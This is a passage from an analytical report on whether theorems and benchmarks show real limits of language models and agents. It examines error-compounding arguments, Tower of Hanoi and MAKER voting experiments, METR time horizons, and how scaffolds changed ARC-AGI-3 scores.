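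Qiao and colleagues then prove that an agent can overcome the limit. It stores the expression in an outside memory and repeats a short cycle:

1. A transformer chooses which operation to do next, such as the 5 − 1 in 2 + 2 × (5 − 1).
2. A simple tool copies out that operation and the numbers on either side of it.
3. A transformer works out the result, here 4.
4. Another tool puts the result back into the expression, which is now 2 + 2 × 4.

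The same transformer can do both jobs, and neither tool does arithmetic. The proof shows that an agent with this general design can imitate any Turing machine, so the single transformer's limit comes from its delivery mechanism.

They also tried the cycle on 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operations, using three existing models. With 30 operations, the agents beat the same models working in a single response by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions, an agent sometimes did no better or slightly worse, since each extra step can introduce a mistake. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, made 341 mathematical errors by itself and 126 as an agent, but its unusable outputs, such as answers in the wrong format, rose from 11 to 90. The theorem concerns expressions with an unbounded number of operations, so it can't explain why the models working in a single response failed at 30. The experiment is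 better evidence that breaking up a calculation helps current models than that they had reached a mathematical limit.

A limit at unbounded length implies very little about tasks of finite size. It guarantees that a system fails at some length, but the first failure might come at a thousand tokens or at more tokens than any computer could store. An eight-digit pocket calculator can't add numbers of every length either, but it is still good enough for household bills. The positive result about agents has a similar gap, because it assumes memory that can grow forever, while real agents and computers have finite memory.

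Any plan people might worry about an AI carrying out is also finite. A theorem of this kind would be reassuring only if it gave the length at which failure starts and that length were shorter than the plan.

### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* that an LLM performs about *N*² · *d* operations on an input of *N* tokens, where *d* is how many numbers represent each token. Some tasks need more operations than that, and they conclude that on these tasks an LLM, or any agent built on one, will be wrong or will be right only by accident. A second agent can't reliably check the first one's work either, because checking may need just as many operations.

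A task can't be done in fewer steps than it needs, but *N*² · *d* undercounts the steps available to a model. The formula describes how the cost of one forward pass grows with long inputs, and it leaves out most of the work on short ones. Sikka and Sikka report that a small Llama model performs about 109 billion operations on any input of 17 tokens. For the formula to give that number, *d* would have to be about 378 million, but in real models it is in the thousands. More importantly, a model runs another pass for every token it writes, so the total is unbounded unless somebody limits the length of the answer.

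Their examples also differ a great deal from one another. The first to consider is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications for two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns. But the grids contain 2*n*² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least about 2*n*² tokens. The paper's own formula then allows

*N*² · *d* ≥ (2*n*²)² · *d* = 4*n*⁴ · *d*

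operations, which is more than *n*³ for every *n*. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 1,000, the task takes a million multiplications and the allowance is 400 billion. Somebody could keep the prompt short by giving a formula for the numbers, but the answer would still have *n*² entries, and writing each one takes at least one more pass.

Volker Strassen found a faster way to multiply matrices than the schoolbook method in the late 1960s. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, so the number of operations needed grows roughly as *n*^2.25. These results show that counting operations doesn't rule out a language model multiplying large matrices without running code, but they don't show that a model would do so correctly. An agent that can run code only has to write a short program.

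Checking a product can be easier still. One can check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B* by choosing a random list *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications and catches a wrong product at least half the time. After 20 independent checks, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

Another example is listing every string of *k* tokens from a given set. With two tokens and *k* = 100, there are about 10^30 strings, and no machine could print them all. This is a function limit, but it applies equally to people and ordinary software. Sikka and Sikka say the limit also covers finding how many strings there are, but that is easy because the answer is 2^100.

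The most interesting example is the traveling salesperson problem, which the courier firm from the first section faces every morning. The task is to prove that a proposed route is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker has to compare every possible route, about 10^17 of them for 20 cities. Better exact methods exist, including one from 1962 that takes roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities. But every known method becomes impractical on the hardest cases as the number of cities grows.

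Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, and expectations about such problems can be wrong. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models disproved a well-known conjecture about how long any program must take on a related logic problem. The result hasn't made such problems easier in practice, because Anthropic's method beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

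A courier firm rarely needs proof that its route is the best possible. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that existing tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases of this routing problem. An AI agent can use the same tools.

Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for believing that reasoning models don't overcome the limits. First, each step still has the same limited amount of computation, and a single step might need more. Merrill and Sabharwal's result answers this for problems in P, since a long calculation can be split into steps that are each small enough. Second, they argue that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, citing a study by Apple researchers in which models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This argument is better, but it is about a resource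 limit, which is set by a model's developer and whoever pays for its use. Sikka and Sikka call their view intuitive and leave a rigorous analysis for later.

They also concede that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mention systems that combine a model with other components. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, which explicitly includes agents. The proof covers a single pass, but an agent may call a model hundreds of times and run programs whose operations don't count toward the model's total.

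The paper attracted little attention until January 2026, when the magazine *Wired* featured it. Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, stated the claim more strongly than the paper did, calling the level of complexity beyond which LLMs fail "pretty low". The paper sets that level at the number of operations a model performs in responding, and reports a measurement of 109 billion operations for a 17-token prompt.

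## The argument that errors multiply with every step

The second test for a limit claim, also original to this report, is whether the argument for it depends on a way of working that the system could change, such as writing an answer from start to finish without going back. A well-known argument of this kind is that a language model will almost certainly fail at any long task because each step brings another chance of a mistake.

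LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put this argument in a formula. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

LeCun concluded that LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He limited this claim to LLMs. In the same slides, he predicted that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, and he proposed a different design that would plan its actions.

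The formula also works for steps larger than a token, such as moves in a puzzle. With an error rate of 1% per step, a system completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. It completes 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. LeCun acknowledged that independence is "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A slide he showed in September 2025 also included the assumption beside the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If errors cluster instead, the same average error rate spoils fewer attempts.

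The assumption about correction matters more. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are unrecoverable in systems that check their work. For example, if a model writes in its chain of thought that 17 × 6 is 92 and then corrects this to 102, the answer is right even though the text contains an error.

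The formula can be saved if *e* counts only the mistakes that the model never fixes, but *e* is then no longer the rate at which the model makes mistakes, and it may be very small. For GPT-5's written multiplications, which were 97.8% correct at about 8,700 tokens each, the formula implies one uncorrected mistake in about 390,000 tokens. That figure can't show whether GPT-5 rarely made mistakes or often corrected them.

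LeCun also gave a reason to doubt that training can keep *e* low everywhere. Developers can train a model on the questions people usually ask, but the possible prompts vastly outnumber those in any training set, and the model may answer an unfamiliar one with nonsense. This is a fair concern about unusual tasks. It also means that the error rate varies with the task, so a rate measured on one kind of work is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

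### Correcting errors by voting

A scaffold can correct some errors without any change to the model. The simplest way is to run the model three times on each step and take the majority answer. For the majority to be wrong, at least two tries must fail on the same step. If the tries are independent, the probability of this is

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

which is about 0.03% when *e* is 1%. The table shows the chance of completing a whole task.

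| Method | Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The vote has to take place at each step, because a model that gets a complete 1,000-step answer right once in 23,000 attempts will almost never produce two correct answers out of three. The software also has to detect when two answers agree, which is easy for a chess move but hard for an essay.

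Voting doesn't help when the tries share their errors. If the 1% error rate comes from 1% of steps that the model gets wrong every time, all three tries fail on those steps and the error rate stays at 1%. Voting raises the error rate if the model is usually wrong. With an error rate of 60% and only one plausible wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

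The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has become a common test of performance on long tasks. It has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Sikka and Sikka cited, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The models had to list every move in one response, without tools, and a simulator checked the moves. The main experiments allowed up to 64,000 tokens and used 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

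Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and soon fell to near zero. Close to that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Including a correct algorithm in the prompt did not help.

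Part of this collapse could come from the scoring. A single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong, so at an error rate of 1% per move, accuracy would fall from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. Some critics blamed the random choice of tokens over such long answers. Shojaee and colleagues then ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With random choice it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Random choice is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model that always picks the most probable token can still make mistakes, and these can add up.

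Other results from the study fit the formula badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. In a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, it went wrong after about four moves. Its error rate varied with the type and size of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen few large river puzzles in training.

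*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests failed to distinguish "reasoning" from "typing". It says the models had some awareness of their length limits, and that a long solution doesn't make a problem hard. It recommends accepting solutions in other forms, which could include a short program that prints the moves.

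The objection about length is much stronger for large puzzles than for small ones. The prompt required a full list of moves in both the chain of thought and the final answer. At roughly ten tokens per move, the two lists would take about 5,000 tokens for eight disks, well within the token limit, but about 82,000 for twelve. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first mistake came at around move 40, long before a model could have run out of tokens. Their revised paper drops puzzles with more than twelve disks.

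The comment also says that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve. The revised paper leaves out river puzzles with six or more pairs of people, but the models already failed with three.

Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to an exam that tests whether students can do calculus by hand. That is reasonable if the aim is to study how a model reasons. It also means their results describe models listing moves without tools in one response, and models might do better under another arrangement.

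### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried another arrangement on the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, called MAKER, completed it without a single error. The model inside was GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. For each move, the scaffold did the following:

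1. It gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and requested one move and the resulting position.
2. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning position to a new call, which received none of the earlier conversation.

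Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and there is only one competing wrong answer. A vote that requires a lead of *k* then picks the right answer with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 for short replies. At that rate, requiring a two-vote lead at each step would complete the whole puzzle about 35% of the time, and requiring a three-vote lead would complete it about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

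Splitting the task also stops an early mistake from confusing the model later. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same puzzle, describes isolating steps as a way to prevent errors from building up in the model's context, the text it has to read. Isolation also makes errors more independent. The vote works because of this independence, even though independence leads to almost certain failure in LeCun's formula.

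The designers put a complete strategy in the prompt: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They also divided the task into single moves and wrote the software that read the replies. This software rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, a check that is useful only for this puzzle.

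Meyerson and colleagues say that the experiment tested only execution (following a plan), not insight (coming up with one). They add that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, and that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. The strategy alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Shojaee and colleagues also supplied an algorithm and saw no improvement, though with different models.

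In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues left more of the work to the model. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to divide up a multiplication problem, and further calls to it voted on the proposals and solved the parts. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. This is some evidence that a model can find the steps as well as carry them out, but a way to break multiplication into steps is already well known.

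Shared errors were the main threat to MAKER. In an early test on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never went wrong on the same step. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted replies instead of repairing them removed some of these cases.

One step took 18 votes. In some of the sample replies, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it thought disk 14 was on top of a peg when the top disk was actually disk 2. The right answer eventually won. If most replies had contained that mistake, the wrong answer would have won, and one such error can make a million-step task fail.

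### Failure rates on longer tasks

Most work does not divide neatly into moves as puzzles do, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the time a person would need for a task. The data came from METR, a research organization that had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related technical work. METR reports a 50% time horizon for each agent, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time.

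Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. If its 50% horizon is *h*, it succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the same curve as (1 − *e*)^*n*, with minutes instead of steps. The horizon acts as a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

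Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes, but he warned that the pattern might not hold for other tasks. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

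*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant rate predicts a ratio of about three. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

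Here *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. When *k* is 1 the failure rate is constant, and when *k* is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

With *k* at 0.6, an agent would complete about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate. But its 99% horizon would be only about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon, compared with about 1/70 under a constant rate. Ord notes that a different curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

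A falling failure-rate curve does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and half carry a 0.1% risk. Average success would be 47% at one hour and 44% at two, while a constant rate across all tasks would predict 22% at two. The overall failure rate would seem to fall, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that many such curves are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay level or rise within a task.

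Zhao then tested the same steps inside shorter and longer tasks. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when Zhao lengthened the task from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

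When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of the first 24 steps. The formula may therefore underestimate errors in one long response and overestimate them when the same work is done in short pieces. The restart required a correct intermediate result, which a real system would have to obtain somehow.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the failure rate rises during long tasks, and recommends planning for shorter tasks than a constant rate would allow. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't settle whether the rate usually rises or falls. But they give good reason to doubt that a single number can describe a model on every task.

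Newer models also have lower failure rates. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete is growing about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024. In Ord's original model, a tenfold longer horizon means a tenfold lower failure rate per minute. METR's paper also compared failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while an older GPT-4 model tended to repeat the failed action.

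These agents work in scaffolds that are not built around a single puzzle, so progress on longer tasks does not require MAKER's design. It is not known whether a leading model of late 2026 could complete the 20-disk puzzle by itself, because the Hanoi experiments used models from 2025. Listing the moves at ten tokens each would take over ten million tokens, more than 160 times the limit in Apple's tests, but a model with a code interpreter would need to write only a short program.

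### Which part is about the function

Part of the argument holds for every system, whether it is a language model, a person or a computer. If each step carries at least some fixed risk of a mistake that nothing corrects, the system will fail at a long enough task. Meyerson and colleagues point out that ordinary computers also lose and flip bits, but people can treat them as reliable because error correction repairs the damage. As with the theorems about inputs of unbounded length, the function limit alone doesn't give the length at which a particular system fails.

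Correcting errors requires a way to tell right steps from wrong ones before a mistake causes lasting harm. If the courier firm's agent sends a van to the wrong town, a later vote can't recover the lost hours. In its paper, METR found that agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback on their actions. Voting helps little there if every try makes the same wrong guess.

The claim that language models in particular must fail at long tasks is about the delivery mechanism. It assumes that the model writes one continuous answer and that nothing checks or repeats its steps. LeCun thought a fix would take a major redesign, but MAKER used an existing language model and changed only the software around it. Anyone who applies the argument to a particular task, such as an AI system carrying out a plan, would therefore have to show that the system can't divide the task into steps and catch enough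 of its mistakes in time.

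## Keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold

Many limit claims rest only on current models repeatedly failing some test, not on a proof or formula. One way to examine such a claim is to keep the model's weights fixed, change the scaffold and see whether the failure remains. If the failure disappears and the new scaffold did not simply supply the answer, the limit belonged to the earlier scaffold. Kojima and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind by adding a sentence to a prompt. The method is ordinary experimental practice and is this report's third test for a limit claim.

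A well-documented example concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the best AI systems could barely play when it came out in March 2026.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, makes the ARC-AGI tests. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine what the player has learned.

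In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Certain markers rotate the symbol or change its color, energy is limited, and each refueling station works only once. The player has to learn all of this by trial and error.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Its technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the private games are much harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Whichever is right, scores on different sets are not comparable.

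The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, its score for that level is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% on that level. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A system that matched the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. The overall score is the average across games, and no game can score more than 100%.

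This formula gives weak play very low scores. A system that finished only the first level of every six-level game, and took nearly five times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.2%.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play games they had never seen. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out people who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for the game VC33, of whom six finished all seven levels and one finished none. OpenAI later used the official game logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

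At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the semi-private games, with 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These scores alone did not show that language models were incapable of learning an unfamiliar game.

### What the official scaffold discarded

The official scaffold was deliberately minimal. The model was told that it was playing a game and should try to win. It had no tools, and its visible replies were carried forward from one turn to the next.

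In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes in the scaffold. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private chain of thought. The model still received a list of past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves too.

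OpenAI ran the same model with two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

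The right baseline for the 38.3% score is 13.3%, because both runs used the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% would exaggerate the gain. OpenAI stood to benefit from a high score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so its scores don't show how much each contributed. Still, neither setting contained any information about the games.

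### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

ARC Prize then made a similar comparison itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for OpenAI's next model on the semi-private games. The Standard scaffold kept only the notes the model wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter preserved the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and used compaction. The table shows the score and the cost, to the nearest hundred dollars, at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

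| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

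The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% under Standard and 98.6% under the Provider Adapter, a gap nearly as large. Reasoning effort hardly mattered under the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to "none", the model beat its best Standard result by 34 points.

Oddly, under the Standard scaffold, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard scaffold keeps. The difference could also be chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, not an average.

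The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games that the model solved under both scaffolds. Even so, the maximum-effort run cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize estimates that it paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's prediction before the launch. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because a system might eventually win the games but would need far more trial and error than a person. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

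The gap between scaffolds has persisted with newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the foundation released on December 4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider's scaffold and 70.3% with the Standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. Someone who saw only the Standard scores might think that Gemini 4 Argon could do only half of what the test requires.

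### Three things a scaffold can contribute

A model may score higher under a new scaffold for different reasons. The scaffold may have removed an obstacle that kept the model from using what it had learned, added a general resource such as memory or the ability to run code, or added human knowledge of the task. This division is original to this report and extends the earlier question of whether a scaffold removes an obstacle or does the task itself.

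OpenAI had trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning in view, but the official scaffold discarded that reasoning. OpenAI's two settings mainly removed this obstacle. Overlooking the scaffold's effect and blaming the model would be auxiliary oversight. The category is not sharply defined, because a summary of old moves could also be called a form of memory.

General resources can raise the score much further. Several teams have tested GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same 25 public games, so its scores form a ladder:

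| Scaffold | What the model had | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | A record of recent moves and its own short notes | 13.3% |
| Official, with OpenAI's two settings | Its past reasoning and a summary of older history | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming | Lasting files and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | Tools for writing, checking and using a program of the game's rules | 96.7% |

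The last two results come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, who built the scaffold of that name. It organizes play as follows:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen after any action.
2. The scaffold replays every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions, and the model revises the program.
3. The scaffold searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches a goal. This uses up no actions in the real game.
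4. The scaffold carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

In one level of LS20, the program predicted that the player's orange key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The program had accounted for 138 of the 139 actions so far. After the model added a rule for the color change, the program accounted for all 139, and a search found a way to finish the level in 15 steps.

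Other models gained about as much. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 45.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, to 86.1% in Schema, and Claude Fable 5 went from 58.7% to 99.2%. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest games. The full scaffold scored 72.9%. Removing the search tool lowered the score to 59.2%, and removing the check on each action lowered it to 52.4%. In one LS20 run without that check, the model's program wrongly treated the refueling stations as reusable. The agent took another 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

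Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right scaffold to use it. That is a reasonable reading of the results on the public games, but those results are self-reported, and anyone designing a scaffold can study the games. Besides a place to run code, Schema also supplies human knowledge about method, though not about any particular game. Its designers decided that a good way to learn a game is to write its rules as a program and test them.

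Some evidence suggests that the method works elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra played 21 public text games with hidden rules from a benchmark called DiG-bench. At medium effort, it won 11 with a basic scaffold and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic scaffold and all 21 with Schema, so Schema added less when the model reasoned more. These are still games with rules to discover, and the results don't show that Schema would help with a task like running a business.

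An earlier announcement from the same team, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), is weaker evidence because its headline score of 98.98% came from running two models, though the weights of each stayed the same. The team first ran Opus 4.8, then reran the games that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher score.

A scaffold with code and memory can still score poorly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* mostly lists self-reported results, but it includes ARC Prize's own run of OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. OpenClaw had both code and memory and scored 5.2% on the public games.

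An extreme case of added human knowledge on the same leaderboard is ARC Prize's "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games. ARC Prize describes it as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". The technical report also describes a scaffold that scores 100% on these games by replaying human play, so its score is not evidence of the model's ability.

Most scaffolds fall between these cases, and it can be hard to tell which part produced the result. Besides swapping in a weaker model, testers can try the scaffold on games its designers have never seen. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) built four versions of an earlier scaffold to separate its parts. The first described how the game worked in text, the second wrote that description as a program, the third also simplified the program at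 intervals, and the fourth required the program to reproduce every recorded observation exactly.

Entries in the ARC Prize competition are harder to interpret because a team can change everything at once. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics processor and no internet access. The system recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. But one of the submissions chosen for the final judging also switched to retrained weights after six hours. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, not any single component.

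### Which score to report

ARC Prize and OpenAI have both made a case for their preferred scaffold. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who designed its scaffold. It writes in its technical report that future AI systems with human-level general intelligence "will not need task-specific external handholding". The Decoder, a news site, reports that Chollet made the same argument on social media, saying that a truly general AI should be able to play these games without special guidance because ordinary people can.

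Early tests supported this worry. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark rarely measures a model in isolation. The official scaffold also involves choices about what to keep and drop, though they are less visible. OpenAI trains its models to use their past reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so it recommends testing with the same settings. A score from a scaffold that nobody uses in practice may be fair to every developer but still be a poor guide to what their products can do.

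ARC Prize's objection is strongest against scaffolds that contain strategies for the games. It is weaker against keeping a model's reasoning, which is not specific to any task. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and AI systems the same procedure. The human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, as ARC Prize points out, but they could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. By that standard, a fair comparison would keep the model's reasoning but leave out Codex and Schema.

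One defense of the Standard scaffold is that a model can write whatever it likes in its visible notes, and that deciding what to write down is part of playing well. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can get quite far this way.

The boundary between a model and its scaffold is also unclear. ARC Prize acknowledges in its technical report that a commercial model might be using its own tools behind its API. It also expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to end up inside commercial models, as it says happened when chain-of-thought prompting led to OpenAI's o1. The forum user momom2 compared the ban on scaffolds to banning chains of thought on the first ARC benchmark, and guessed that the games would become easy once developers trained models to build their own scaffolds.

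Since September, ARC Prize has reported both scores with separate labels, which is sensible because they have different uses. The Standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. The provider's score is more relevant to a claim that AI systems cannot do something, since one success with an ordinary scaffold refutes that claim. EconoTimes (2026), a news site, notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. A reader who saw only that number could make the opposite mistake and assume that the model would do as well in any scaffold.

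### When the failure remains

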